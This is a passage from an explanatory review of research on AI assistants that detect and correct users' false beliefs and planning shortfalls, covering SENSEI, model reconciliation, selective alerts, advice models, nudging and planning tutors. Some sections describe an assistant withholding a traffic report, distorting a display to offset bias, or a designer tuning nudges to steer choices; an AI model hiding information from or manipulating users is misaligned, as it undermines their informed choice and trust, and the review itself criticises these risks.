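SENSEI represents knowledge in PDDL, a standard, human-readable language for describing planning problems. A PDDL description consists of separate blocks. An action block states what must be true before someone can take an action and what the action changes, and an objects block gives each object's type. Hiranaka and colleagues treat each block as one component of knowledge. A user with a misconception has the same list of components as the expert, but a different version of at least one.

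To get training data, the researchers alter the expert's description in one of three ways and have a planning program find the best plan under the altered version. They may swap the types of two objects, which simulates a cook who mistakes the salt for sugar. They may delete a harmful side effect, which simulates a cook who doesn't know that a metal brush scratches the pan. Or they may give an action a prohibitive cost so that the planner avoids it, which simulates a cook who can't open a can. They therefore know which misconception produced each plan.

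Given the expert's knowledge, the expert's plan and the user's plan, SENSEI proceeds as follows:

1. A pretrained code model turns the components and both plans into lists of numbers.
2. A small network examines one component at a time, together with the two plans and the difference between them, and estimates the probability that the user has this component wrong. It flags any component above 0.5.
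3. For each flagged component, another network changes the numbers for the expert's version into a prediction of the user's version, and a decoder turns the result back into PDDL. For the confused cook, this would be an objects block that lists the salt as sugar.
4. The assistant sends a message that corrects this component.

The system leaves unflagged components alone, so a user who is wrong only about the brush should hear only about the brush.

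Real users may have several misconceptions at once, which can interfere with each other in the plan. The researchers train SENSEI only on plans with a single misconception but test it on plans with two or three. To prepare it for these, they average the numbers that represent two simulated users' plans and train the network to flag the misconceptions of both. Without this step, the share of misconceptions that SENSEI located and reconstructed in the cooking task fell from 76% to 22%.

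They tested the system on three simulated tasks: cooking breakfast, making soup in a version of the video game Overcooked, and operating a planetary rover that collects samples and sends back images. In the table, recall is the share of real misconceptions that the system located and reconstructed correctly, and precision is the share of its corrections that were needed and right. The F1 score combines the two.

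| Task | Components | SENSEI recall | SENSEI precision | SENSEI F1 | Single network F1 | GPT-5.2 F1 | Random F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breakfast | 26 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| Overcooked | 51 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.46 |
| Rover | 34 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.28 |

The single network produces the user's version of every component in one step, without first identifying which ones are wrong. Its score of 0.18 on the rover task doesn't match its recall and precision on that task, which imply about 0.35. The random method picks among the components that were wrong somewhere in the training data, and it beats the single network in Overcooked. Locating the error is the hard part, since SENSEI reconstructed the user's version correctly at least 97% of the time once it had found a faulty component.

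GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B did badly, but the comparison was strict, since each model had to produce PDDL with exactly the same meaning as the true misconception. Accepting a correct explanation in words raised GPT-5.2's score in Overcooked from 0.08 to 0.19, which is still poor, though newer models might do better.

At the standard setting, at least a third of SENSEI's corrections were wrong or unneeded. On the rover task, which had only 13 training plans, more than half were. Requiring stronger evidence before flagging a component raised precision above 80%, but SENSEI then missed about 40% of the misconceptions.

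### What the 20 people showed

Twenty people aged 20 to 30 then played the modified Overcooked game. Hiranaka and colleagues left two gaps in each person's knowledge, for example by not telling them that a key press opens a locked door or that tomatoes need careful handling. Participants played once, read SENSEI's messages and played again. The overlap in steps between their plans and the expert's rose from 0.74 to 0.84, where 1 means identical plans. Participants rated the messages 4.27 out of 5 for helpfulness.

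The reported 90% correction rate for misconceptions is SENSEI's recall (0.895), the share of withheld facts that the system identified. Nobody tested what people believed afterwards. Precision was 0.555. On average, people counted 1.9 helpful tips and 1.6 unhelpful ones. Some tips could hardly have helped, because the system had prepared messages for only six misconceptions. When it predicted a different one, it printed that it had detected a gap but could disclose nothing more.

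The study also had no group that played twice without guidance, so some of the improvement may come from practice. Everyone repeated the same task, so the study did not test whether people carry a correction over to new tasks, which is the main claim for this kind of help.

It is unclear whether most of these people had false beliefs, because five of the six gaps were missing instructions. Someone who can't open a door knows they are missing something and will welcome the answer, whereas User A isn't aware of missing anything and already has a figure that contradicts the message. In the exception, the researchers disguised a serving counter as an ordinary one and gave an ordinary counter the serving colour. More cases like that would better test whether people give up a belief when an assistant contradicts it.

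SENSEI also assumes that users plan rationally given their beliefs. If a cook knows that a metal brush scratches pans but uses one without thinking ahead, SENSEI would wrongly infer that the cook doesn't know this. If the cook did it again after being told, the correction would seem to have failed.

Some of the simulated misconceptions are about the present state rather than how things work. For example, a user may mistake the spoiled milk for the fresh milk, and correcting this helps only until the milk runs out.

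### The smallest set of facts that makes the right plan look right

Many of a user's false beliefs may not affect the decision at hand. In AI planning research, model reconciliation is a method for choosing which false beliefs to correct. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues introduced it in 2017 to explain the behaviour of robots. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) describes a setting in which a person finds an AI agent's behaviour strange because they are wrong about its goals or abilities. The agent can behave as the person expects, or it can explain itself and change the expectation. A good explanation depends on who receives it, just as a doctor explains a diagnosis differently to a patient and to a colleague.

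An assistant can use the same method for the user's own choices. Let $D$ be the set of points on which the user's internal model $\hat T$ differs from the truth, and let $\pi^*$ be the right plan. The assistant looks for

$$\min_{E\subseteq D}|E|\quad\text{such that}\quad \pi^*\text{ is the best plan under }\hat T\text{ corrected by }E$$

Suppose a user of the two routes has three false beliefs. They think that the gate is open 95% of the time when it is open 10% of the time, that the trip takes 18 minutes when the gate is shut when it takes 30, and that the long route takes 16 minutes when it takes 14. The right plan is the long route. Here is how the routes look to this user, in minutes, after each possible single correction:

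| Fact corrected | Short route | Long route |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10.4 | 16 |
| Time of the long route | 10.4 | 14 |
| Time when the gate is shut | 11.0 | 16 |
| How often the gate is open | 17.2 | 16 |

Only the last correction makes the long route look better, so the assistant can get the user onto the right route with one sentence and leave the other two errors uncorrected.

The shorter message can lead to mistakes on later trips. If the same user must choose between the gate route and one that takes 20 minutes, they will take the gate route because they still think it averages 17.2 minutes, when it really averages 28. The smallest explanation fixes the decision at hand, while SENSEI tries to fix everything it finds, and so tells people things that don't matter or that they already know. For a task the user will do once, the short message is probably better. If they will keep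 making similar decisions, the assistant should also correct their belief about how long the route takes when the gate is shut.

For user B, $D$ is empty, so the assistant has no fact to supply. Model reconciliation guarantees only that the right plan would look best to someone who worked out all the consequences.

The method also requires knowing the user's internal model in advance. Both Hiranaka and colleagues and Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, criticise earlier work for assuming that this model is known. Besch and colleagues avoid this assumption by waiting for the user to ask a question. Their robot is a wheelchair-mounted arm for people with severe motor impairments. A user might ask it why it can't grasp the greenish cup, which shows part of the user's model, namely that the user expects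 the robot to know about the cup and to be able to pick it up.

A language model then compares the question with the robot's stored information. It checks whether the robot has information about this kind of object, whether the action is available, whether the robot currently detects the object, and whether a precondition is unmet, such as grasping a bottle before pouring from it. The robot reports the mismatch.

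Sometimes the robot is the one with the false belief. If it says it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, the user can reply that the drawer is closed, and the system changes the robot's record. This is an advantage over SENSEI, which always treats the expert's model as the truth. But a user who is wrong about the drawer can give the robot the same false belief.

The evaluation tested whether the system's explanations were correct. In a pilot, the experimenters commanded the real robot through two sequences of household tasks, and the system answered every question correctly. They then ran 40 recorded situations three times each on a simulated copy of the robot. The system's explanations of why the robot had failed to find an object were correct in 100% of runs, its explanations of unmet preconditions in 79%, and its suggestions for fixing a problem in 78%. Many of the errors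 about preconditions came from names like "ikea_bagganas", the product name for a kitchen cabinet, which the language model sometimes interpreted as a bag. Adding a short dictionary raised accuracy on preconditions to 92%. A model given only the camera image did much worse throughout. No users with impairments took part, and the study did not measure whether anyone understood the robot better after an explanation.

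### Whether a false belief is worth mentioning

If someone wrongly thinks the apple is on the table but doesn't want an apple, the false belief does them no harm. *MindHelper* tests whether robots help only when needed. The robot watches a simulated home and keeps track of what each person has seen. It should do nothing until a false belief or an unstated goal stops someone from finishing a task, and then it must act within a set period.

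The system built for this test, MindClaw, keeps one table for where things are and another for where each person thinks they are. It stayed silent in 99.9% of the cases where nobody needed help, but intervened at the right time in only about 36% of the cases where somebody did. It completed 14% of the tasks, and none when its tables were removed. The nine general-purpose models tested did worse. The best results among them were 12% for timely interventions and 4% for completed tasks. One of them never intervened, which gave it a perfect score for staying silent when nobody needed help. All of these results come from simulators.

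Waiting to correct a false belief until it blocks the task makes sense for misplaced apples, but less so for other errors. The short route always gets User A there, but late, so A's false belief never blocks the task. The novice cook learns that sealed shells are dangerous only after the egg explodes. If a mistake is serious, irreversible or sure to recur, the assistant should correct the belief without waiting for the task to stall.

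*MindHelper* also calls its task "false-belief correction", but the robot mostly corrects the situation rather than the belief. The benchmark gives the robot credit for bringing the man his apple, whether or not he now knows where apples are kept. The apple may be all he wants, but bringing it to him isn't evidence that supplying information works.

### When information fails

Telling people what they already know is the most common failure, as SENSEI's unhelpful tips did. This does little harm when someone has time to read an extra line, but more when messages compete for attention.

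In *Must AI Spell It Out?*, Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) measured this with 114 people who monitored four simulated drones. In each round, they watched a grid of 24 changing numbers for about 17 seconds, with help from a voice assistant, and clicked on any that became critical, which happened three or four times. A briefing before each round told them about either 75% or 30% of the problems to come.

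For half of the participants, the assistant announced every problem in full, in the order they arose, until it ran out of speaking time. For the other half, it used a model of what the listener already knew. If the briefing had mentioned that drone 3's battery would fail, the assistant said only "battery low" and used the time saved to announce something else.

People were good at filling in what the shortened alerts left out. Their first click was right 93% of the time, whereas a listener going by the words alone would have picked the right number 29% of the time. By the end of the round, they found the problem after 95% of the shortened alerts, compared with 98% of the full ones. People took about 0.6 seconds longer to work out the meaning after a shortened alert ended, but the shortened alerts were 1.1 seconds shorter, so people reached the right number about half a second sooner.

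Overall, people detected 85.8% of problems with the selective assistant and 78.5% with the complete one. The gain came almost entirely from rounds with the thin briefing, where the figures were 86.0% and 74.5%. With the fuller briefing, they were 85.7% and 82.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Earlier simulations had predicted the largest gain for the best-informed listeners, since they could fill in the most. In practice, the selective assistant spent its time on problems the briefing had left out, mentioning 94% of them, compared with 38% for the complete assistant. The complete assistant mentioned none of the 332 problems that arose late in a round, because it had run out of time.

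The study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the shorter wording, because the selective assistant also chose different problems and different moments. It also had exact information about what people knew, because the researchers had set that knowledge through the briefing. No real assistant has this advantage. If an assistant wrongly assumes that someone knows about drone 3, it will say "battery low" and the person won't know which battery it means.

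People did not end up understanding the situation better, either. When asked after each round which numbers had become critical, the two groups were about equally accurate. People may have acted on an alert and then forgotten it. Forgetting does no harm when the information expires in seconds, but it makes a correct action after a message weak evidence that the user has learned anything. For a lasting misconception, an assistant should check again later.

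Information also fails when the user can't work out what follows from it. A user told that the gate is open one day in ten still has to notice that the gate matters to this trip, then multiply, add and compare. A user with both A's false belief and B's short planning accepts the odds but keeps taking the short route, which looks like rejecting the message. The assistant can check whether the user has worked out what the odds imply by asking how long they now expect the short route to take. An answer of 28 minutes shows that they have, but a user who says 10 minutes needs the worked-out result, because repeating the odds more clearly would only give them more to process.

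### Withholding information on purpose

In the drone study, the selective assistant left things out because speaking took time. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) shows that more information can hurt a person with an assistant even when messages take no time or effort. A single perfect decision-maker, by contrast, provably never does worse with more information, since it can always ignore a fact.

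An assistance game is a model in which a person and an assistant want the same outcome, but only the person knows exactly what it is. In a partially observable assistance game, neither of them sees everything. Emmons and colleagues define an action as interfering if the assistant could have taken another action, with the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, that would have given the person a strictly more informative signal. A signal is strictly more informative than another if one could produce the other from it without knowing the true state, but not the reverse. The short drone alerts wouldn't count as interference, because a longer alert would have used up speaking time and so had a different effect on the world.

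"Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games" gives three reasons why an assistant with the person's interests at heart might interfere with what the person observes. First, the assistant may know something that it can communicate only through its choice of what to show. Second, if the person simply picks whatever has the best immediate outcome, the assistant may want to hide a fact to learn their preferences from what they choose without it. This reason disappears if the person plays optimally or can tell the assistant what they prefer. Third, the person may choose noisily, as in the softmax model, and make more errors with complete information than without it.

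The noisy case can arise in a choice between two roads. Road X is always quicker than road Y, by 4 minutes on quiet days and 24 minutes on busy ones. The two kinds of day are equally common, and the assistant has a traffic report that shows which kind it is. Without the report, a softmax user with $\beta=0.5$ per minute expects X to be 14 minutes quicker and almost never picks Y. With the report, the user expects a gap of only 4 minutes on quiet days and picks Y on 12% of them. The user loses about 14 seconds a day on average with the report, and less than one second without it. The report can't improve the choice because X is always quicker, and on quiet days it makes a mistake more likely by lowering the expected gap.

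Acting on this result is risky because the assistant must be sure the information can't change the right answer. Suppose it has misjudged the roads, and Y is in fact 10 minutes quicker on quiet days while X is 38 minutes quicker on busy ones. The average is the same, so a user without the report still takes X every day and now loses 5 minutes a day. With the report, the loss would be about 2 seconds, so the assistant has risked 5 minutes to save 14 seconds. In an assistance game, the assistant also doesn't fully know what the user wants. A user who likes the view from road Y on quiet days has a use for the report that the assistant never considered.

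The result also depends on the user's errors being random. An assistant that fits the softmax model to user A will conclude that A chooses very noisily, and might then hide the one number that would have corrected A's belief. Emmons and colleagues call this interference, not deception, because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities, though with less certainty. But hardly any users know the policy of their software, and a person who later learns that the assistant withheld the report has reason to doubt everything else it shows them. To make a hard choice easier, the assistant can put its conclusion first and leave the report available underneath, which gives a noisy user most of the benefit without hiding anything.

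*Assisted Perception*, by Reddy and colleagues, alters the display to offset a user's known perceptual bias. The assistant needs its own estimate of the state and a model of how the user interprets what they see. For example, if the operator of a remote vehicle judges an obstacle 10 metres away to be 12 metres away, the assistant can draw it at 8.3 metres so that the operator judges the distance correctly.

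Altering the display helps when an explanation wouldn't, because knowing that you misjudge distances does not stop you from misjudging them. But it leaves the bias in place, so the operator will still misjudge distances in a vehicle without the altered display. As with corrected controls, it becomes harmful if the operator learns to allow for the bias, because they will then take the 8.3 metres at face value and brake too early.

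## Doing the computation for the user

User B knows the odds but stops planning before the gate, so B needs the result of a calculation, not another fact. An assistant can supply that result, or help B reach it, in at least five ways that leave B with different amounts of work.

| What the assistant offers | On the gate trip | What B still has to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommended action | "Have you considered the long route?" | Judge the long route against the short one |
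| Worked-out comparison | "28 minutes on average against 14." | Pick the smaller number |
| Hint | "What happens at the gate?" | Plan the rest of the trip, then compare |
| Layout | A map that shows the gate before anything else | Notice the gate, plan the rest, then compare |
| Training | Practice trips, with feedback when B stops planning too early | Everything, on every later trip |

The bare recommendation is the quickest to read, but B will probably refuse it.

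### Why people refuse good advice

A bare suggestion doesn't change how the user estimates the value of the suggested action, so in De Peuter and Kaski's user model, B switches to the long route only 12% of the time and A only 18%.

Now suppose the assistant adds the comparison. B had only a rough guess for the short route, and nothing B believes conflicts with 28 minutes. If B adopts that figure, the long route looks 14 minutes quicker, and the same rule gives a 99.9% chance that B switches.

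A has already done the sum and got 11 minutes. If A relies only on that figure, the chance of switching stays at 18%, however good the advice is. But if A gives the assistant's figure a weight of just 10%, A expects 12.7 minutes and switches 34% of the time. At a weight of 50%, A expects 19.5 minutes and switches 94% of the time. A false belief therefore matters most when the user has little reason to think that the assistant knows better. De Peuter and Kaski cite earlier evidence that people who misunderstand a problem reject advice that is in their interest.

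The hint works as well as the comparison for B, if B can do the sum. It doesn't help A, who already plans past the gate. With the hint, the assistant needs to know less about what B wants. The figures 28 and 14 include only minutes, but B can also consider that the long route is muddy while planning the rest of the trip. However, the assistant has to know where B's planning stops, or it will ask about a step B has already considered.

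### Choosing advice that the user will take

De Peuter and Kaski call their method AI-advised decision-making. They have in mind work such as architecture, where an architect knows how to design houses but has never designed this one, and can't write down a formula for what would make it good. The assistant knows the available actions, the true dynamics and a family of possible goals, and it has to infer the rest. It works in a loop:

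1. The assistant keeps a large set of guesses about the user, 1,024 of them in one experiment. Each guess pairs a possible goal with a possible bias.
2. For each guess, a user model predicts what such a user would do after each piece of advice.
3. A planner draws one guess at a time and simulates giving advice, the user's response and the advice that would follow. After many simulations, the assistant gives the advice that led to the best results on average.
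4. The user acts, and the assistant reweights its guesses accordingly.

Advice $a'$ can change the situation only through what the user then does. For a user with goal $\omega$ and bias $\theta$, the chance of reaching state $s'$ is therefore

$$P(s'\mid s,a')=\sum_{a}\hat\pi(a\mid s,a';\theta,\omega)\,T(s'\mid s,a)$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the user model and $T$ the true dynamics. This makes the best advice different from the best action. Suppose a baker underestimates demand. Baking ten trays would earn 5 more than the baker's own plan, but the baker would accept that advice only 20% of the time. Eight trays would earn 3 more, and the baker would accept 70% of the time. The expected gains are 1 and 2.1, so the assistant recommends eight.

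### Advice against automation

De Peuter and Kaski tested the method only on simulated users. In the first task, a tourist planned a day of at most 12 hours, choosing from 100 sights. Each sight had a location, a visiting time, a price and some topics, and the assistant didn't know which topics the tourist liked or how much they minded paying. The tourist judged by eye how a new stop would change the walk and looked at most three changes ahead. About half of the tourists also had an anchoring bias, so they considered only sights within 500 metres of their current route.

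The rival systems did the planning themselves. One first watched the tourist to infer their goal and bias, then planned the rest of the trip alone. Another asked the tourist to choose between pairs of trips before taking over. A third planned alone by default but could hand a decision back to the tourist.

Over 75 runs, the advised tourists had significantly better trips than all the others from the 18th interaction onward. The rival assistants started ahead because they could fill a whole day at once, while the advised tourist had to make every change. The adviser's estimate of the tourist's goal was only slightly better than its rivals'. De Peuter and Kaski think the adviser did better mainly because a tourist can ignore a bad suggestion, while a bad automatic change stays in the plan. Assistants that assumed every tourist was anchored, or that none was, did significantly worse after 11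 interactions than the one that inferred the bias.

A hybrid assistant that could either give advice or change the trip itself beat the automated systems from the 8th interaction onward. It could add a distant sight that an anchored tourist would never have considered. For tourists without the bias, the ability to make direct changes gave no significant advantage. The tourist can't stop the hybrid from making a bad change. The simulation makes this look safer than it is because it defines a refusal to walk far as a bias, whereas a real tourist may have a good reason to turn down a distant sight, such as sore feet.

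In the second task, the user managed stocks of three products and decided at each of 50 steps how much to make. The user knew the full range of possible demand but couldn't do the computation needed to plan with it, so they planned with a single number, the average plus or minus some multiple of the spread. An optimistic user made too much and paid for storage, and a pessimistic one ran out and lost customers. Both mistakes came from limited computation, though they look like the result of false beliefs about demand.

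| Assistance in the stock task | Total reward (mean ± standard error) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 123.7 ± 11.7 |
| Automation, with some decisions handed back | 163.1 ± 8.7 |
| Automation after watching 10 decisions | 165.6 ± 9.0 |
| Advice and automation | 175.0 ± 8.3 |
| Advice | 185.5 ± 8.5 |
| Automation that knows the user's true goal | 187.6 ± 7.6 |

These results come from 20 runs. Advice did almost as well as a system that knew the goal, but it required the user to make every decision. When the user made only a few decisions, it was best to automate from the start without asking anything. The hybrid did best from 19 user decisions until advice alone overtook it at 50.

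The simulated users suited the method in two ways. They followed the same model that the assistant used to predict them, and De Peuter and Kaski did not test what happens when that model is wrong. In the day-trip task, the simulated tourists were ten times as sharp when judging a suggestion as when choosing for themselves, so they nearly always refused advice that looked bad to them. The safety of advice depends on such refusals, so people who accept suggestions without much thought would lose this protection. De Peuter and Kaski warn that an assistant with an accurate model of someone's biases could exploit them.

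### Proposals that are too hard to check

A user may also refuse a suggestion because judging it takes too much work. A programmer who receives a rewrite of an entire program may not know whether it is an improvement. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* builds this into ProSE, a framework for proposal-based sequential assistance in which a refusal can mean that the proposal is either poor or too hard to check.

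The model starts with what the user would do without any effort, which is to refuse more readily the further the proposal departs from the present state. Effort pulls the user towards whichever response is worth more. Together these give the acceptance formula that appeared earlier as a repair to softmax choice:

$$p=P(\text{accept})=\sigma\big(\kappa\,[\Delta V-\rho\,g(d)]\big)$$

Here $\Delta V$ is again the gain, $g(d)$ the burden of checking a change of size $d$, and $\rho$ the weight of that burden.

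Suppose the rewrite is worth 4 units to the programmer and has size 3, with $\kappa=1$, $\rho=0.5$ and a burden that grows with the square of the size. The burden term is 0.5 × 9 = 4.5, which is more than the gain, so the programmer accepts 38% of the time. If the assistant splits the rewrite into three edits of size 1, each worth a third as much, the burden term falls to 0.5 per edit and the programmer accepts each one 70% of the time. On average the programmer gets 2.8 of the 4 units instead of 1.5. Splitting the rewrite works only if each edit is useful without the others.

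Splitting also helps distinguish the two reasons for a refusal. If the rewrite had been worth nothing, the programmer would have accepted only 38% of the small edits.

The same burden applies to the worked-out comparison. B can read "28 minutes against 14" in a second, but checking it takes the calculation that B skipped. Showing the arithmetic beside the result makes the check easier if B doesn't accept figures on trust.

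An assistant that wants to learn $\rho$ faces an awkward trade-off. The amount that a single yes or no reveals about it (the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the response is to the setting) is

$$I(d)=\kappa^2\,g(d)^2\,p\,(1-p)$$

A small proposal takes hardly any checking, so the response gives little information about how burdensome the user finds checking, and $g(d)^2$ is small. The user will almost certainly refuse a huge proposal, so $p(1-p)$ is small. The most informative size lies in between. At the size where acceptance and refusal are equally likely, $p(1-p)$ is at its peak, where its slope is zero, while $g(d)^2$ is still rising. The information is therefore still rising there, so its maximum must lie at a larger size, where the user will probably refuse. The proof assumes that the burden of checking eventually outgrows the value of larger changes.

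With the settings above and a gain equal to the size of the change, the user is most likely to accept a proposal of size 1, which they accept 62% of the time. The most informative proposal has a size of about 3. The user accepts it only 17% of the time, but it reveals about 50 times as much about $\rho$ as the proposal of size 1. An assistant that always makes the proposal most likely to be accepted will therefore learn very slowly how much this user can check.

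To test whether this affects results, the study simulated a user who starts in a corridor that splits into four branches and wants to reach the end of one of them. The assistant doesn't know which one and can make five proposals. Its planner looks two proposals ahead and works out how each possible response would change its estimates. When checking took a lot of effort, the user reached the preferred end in 51.5% of 200 runs. The rate was 21.5% with a planner that also learned about the user but looked only one proposal ahead, and zero with one that always proposed the most valuable state. It was 99% with a planner that knew the user's settings from the start. When checking took less effort, looking ahead gave no advantage.

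A second simulation allowed only two proposals, so the assistant could either guess the user's goal immediately or use the first proposal to test the user and find out. The planner tested the user in every run and succeeded in 81.5% of them. A planner that looked equally far ahead but ignored what it would learn from the first response never tested the user and succeeded in 55.5%. The simulated users responded exactly as the assistant's model assumed, and distance was measured in steps. Counting steps won't suit every task because, in programming for instance, a short change that affects many other files may be harder to check than a long one that affects none.

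### Making the useful fact cheaper to find

An assistant can also leave the choice and the reasoning to the user and just reduce the effort of considering the right thing. Changes to how a choice looks that steer people without restricting them are known as nudges. Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths (2020), in *Optimal nudging*, proposed a way to compute them in four steps:

1. Model the decision as a series of mental operations, each of which has a cost and improves the person's beliefs about the options.
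2. List the permitted changes. Here the assistant may lower the cost of some operations, up to a fixed total.
3. State the goal as a formula, such as the value of the final choice minus the effort spent on it.
4. Search for the change that scores highest.

In the experiment, 150 people recruited online played a game that makes thinking visible. Players chose between six options whose payoffs depended on the colour of a ball drawn at random. They could see the odds for each colour, but most payoffs were hidden, and revealing one took up to four clicks, each of which lost the player a point. In half of the rounds, the program reduced these losses by 6 points in total, where its model predicted the greatest benefit. In the other half, it distributed the same total reduction at random.

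People earned 89.66 points a round with the computed cuts and 81.55 with the random ones. Most of the difference came from better choices, which earned them 93.14 points rather than 85.54 before clicks were deducted. They also lost slightly fewer points to clicks, 3.48 rather than 3.99.

The method requires the hidden payoffs as input, since it selects which of them are worth revealing. An assistant with this information could simply announce the best option, but the nudge is still useful when the user would rather see the evidence than rely on the assistant's recommendation. However, the designer can set any goal for the method, including maximizing the chance that people pick the option the designer prefers. With that goal, the same search would reveal whichever payoffs make that option look good.

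Callaway and colleagues also acknowledge that their model ignores what people may infer from a nudge. If the map puts the gate first, B may take this as a warning. *Nudges for Thinkers* argues more broadly that people actively determine what they do, while theories of nudging treat them as lazy and largely unaware of their reasons. A layout that works because users take it as advice will stop working once they distrust the designer.

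Default options are a stronger nudge. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, analysed human data from a similar game about baskets of prizes. People could accept a default basket, the one with the most prizes overall, or choose for themselves. They earned about 161 points without the default and 175 with it. Random choice earns 150, and the best possible play earns about 184. The default suits someone who values all the prizes about equally, so it helps less when a person's tastes are unusual.

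Language models playing the same game reacted much more strongly to the default. GPT-4o Mini scored 143 points without it and about 180 with it. A builder who tests a layout on language models instead of people risks overestimating its effect, though the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier and newer ones may behave differently.

### Teaching people to plan

All the help described so far has to be available each time the user makes a decision. In *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies*, Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022) instead tried to improve how people plan. In their game, a player moves a spider through a web in three steps and gains or loses money at each place. The amounts are hidden, and the player can pay a dollar to reveal one. A player can gain or lose up to 4 dollars on the first step, 8 on the second and 48 on the last, so short-sighted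 players do badly.

The program first computed the best way to plan, which in this web is to look at the final places first and stop as soon as one of them shows 48. It then tutored the player by comparing the value of each look with that of the best planning step available. If the player had chosen a poor place to look, they had to wait, and the program highlighted where they should have looked.

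Other players received feedback on their moves instead, such as "You should have gone left". This is in effect a recommended action that arrives too late. *A computational process-tracing method for measuring people's planning strategies* describes such feedback for the same kind of game. The program displays whether the move was suboptimal and imposes a delay proportional to how much worse it was than the best move. Another group practised without feedback, and then everyone took a test without help. A score of 0 on the test is equivalent to choosing a path at random, and 100 is equivalent to planning as well as the best known strategy.

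| Test | Feedback on planning | Feedback on moves | No feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same web | 94.4 | 73.5 | 77.0 |
| Five-step flight planning | 74.6 | 57.0 | 57.5 |
| Five-step flight planning, a day later | 81.2 | 49.0 | 57.6 |
| Web with equal stakes at every step | 77.2 | 63.0 | 59.0 |
| Planning a cheap road trip | 52.2 | 48.8 | 43.9 |

(The players in the fourth row also trained on the web with equal stakes.)

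Feedback on planning worked better than feedback on moves or practice alone in the first four tests. Feedback on moves was no better than practice alone, so telling people the right answer after each mistake did not teach them how to find it. In the first test, people who received feedback on planning began 97.7% of rounds by looking at a final place, compared with 66.1% for people who received no feedback.

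The benefit of training was smaller on the road trip, which had the same structure as the web but looked nothing like it. The trained group still did better than people who had practised without feedback, but its lead over the group with feedback on moves could be due to chance. Callaway and colleagues expect even less transfer outside the laboratory, because people who do both tasks in a single online session can guess that they are related.

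In a further experiment, the delay and the highlighted advice together improved test scores significantly, but neither did so alone. People apparently needed both to experience a penalty for a bad planning step and to see a better one.

The players learned the strategy more than they learned when to use it. They kept looking at the end first even after Callaway and colleagues moved them to an environment where doing so brought no particular advantage. The habit would help user B, because most of the variation in B's trip comes from the gate. It would not help A, who already looks at the gate but misjudges it.

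This kind of tutor needs to observe people's thinking. In the web, every look requires a click, so the program has a record of the planning. B plans the morning trip without touching anything, so an assistant would have to ask B about the planning or rehearse the trip with B on a screen.

### What remains when the help stops

If an assistant gives B the comparison every morning, B has no reason to learn to plan past the gate. The best-known evidence of this danger comes from a trial in school mathematics, reported in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025). Nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practised with a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, with a tutoring version that gave hints and held back the answers, or without AI. Compared with practice without AI, practice grades were 48% higher with the chatbot and 127% higher with the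 tutor. In an exam without AI, the students who had used the chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. The tutoring version largely removed this harm, but it didn't produce better exam results than ordinary practice.

The 17% is a gap between students who practised with the chatbot and students who practised alone. It does not mean that the chatbot group forgot what they used to know. They probably learned less because the chatbot did part of the practice for them. A few practice sessions at school are weak evidence about whether an adult who already plans well would lose that skill after relying on an assistant for years.

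In the spider experiments, by contrast, the trained players kept their advantage for at least a day after they stopped using the tutor. The tutor corrected their planning but never planned for them, so they got as much practice as the other players. These experiments differ from the school trial in task, participants and rewards, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it is consistent with the difference between the chatbot and the hints.

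Losing some unaided skill matters less if people know when they need help. *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* studied this with reminders, which people can use instead of memory. In two experiments, people predicted how well they would do unaided and then received feedback. Their confidence became more accurate, and their use of reminders came closer to optimal. Making predictions without feedback did not significantly reduce the bias. Earlier studies had found little evidence that such feedback changes what people do.

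Before displaying the 28 minutes, an assistant for B could follow this procedure and ask how long B expects the short route to take. Answering takes B a few seconds, keeps B estimating, and lets the assistant track whether the estimates improve.

To check for lost skill, the assistant has to withhold its help now and then. A good test is a trip that B used to plan well without help, such as the one with the gate near the start, where B took the short route on only 5% of mornings. If B now takes the short route much more often when the assistant is silent, B has stopped planning trips that B could once plan alone. The gate trip is a worse test because, after a month of comparisons, B may just remember that the long route is quicker.

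## Changing or overriding the user's action

A user can ignore a message or refuse a recommendation. When software sits between the user and a machine, as in a drone, a robot arm or a modern car, it can also change the user's action. It can do this in four main ways, each of which usually takes more control from the user than the one before.

| Intervention | What the machine does | What the assistant has to know |
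| --- | --- | --- |
| Translation | Takes the action that has the effect the user expected | How the user thinks the controls work, and how they really work |
| Blending | Mixes the user's command with its own | The user's goal |
| Blocking | Carries out the user's action unless it is dangerous | Which outcomes the user wants to avoid |
| Replacement | Takes the action it considers best | The user's goal, and a better way to reach it |

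The order is rough, because a blend that gives the machine 90% of the control takes more control from the user than a block that happens once a year.

### What translation does for each kind of user

An operator uses four buttons to drive a cart around a warehouse, and each press moves it one square. The target is three squares to the right, but the two squares in between form a blind alley with a wall at the end. The shortest route is up one square, right three and down one, which takes five moves. An operator who enters the alley, sees the wall and comes back out needs nine.

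Two operators both start by pressing "right". One has worked out the whole trip and wants to go up, but believes that the "right" and "up" buttons are swapped. The other knows the buttons but looks only two moves ahead and judges each resulting position by its distance from the target. Two moves to the right would leave the cart one square from the target, while going up and then right would leave it three squares away, so "right" looks better.

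The transfer rule from the Lunar Lander study takes the action whose real result is the next state the user expected. The confused operator expected the square above, so the rule moves the cart up. If it does this for every press, the cart arrives in five moves, and the assistant doesn't need the target's location. The short-sighted operator expected the square to the right, so the rule moves the cart right and the trip still takes nine moves.

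If the assistant mistakes the short-sighted operator for the confused one, it turns "right" into "up". That happens to be the best first move, but the next press of "right" sends the cart up again, away from the target.

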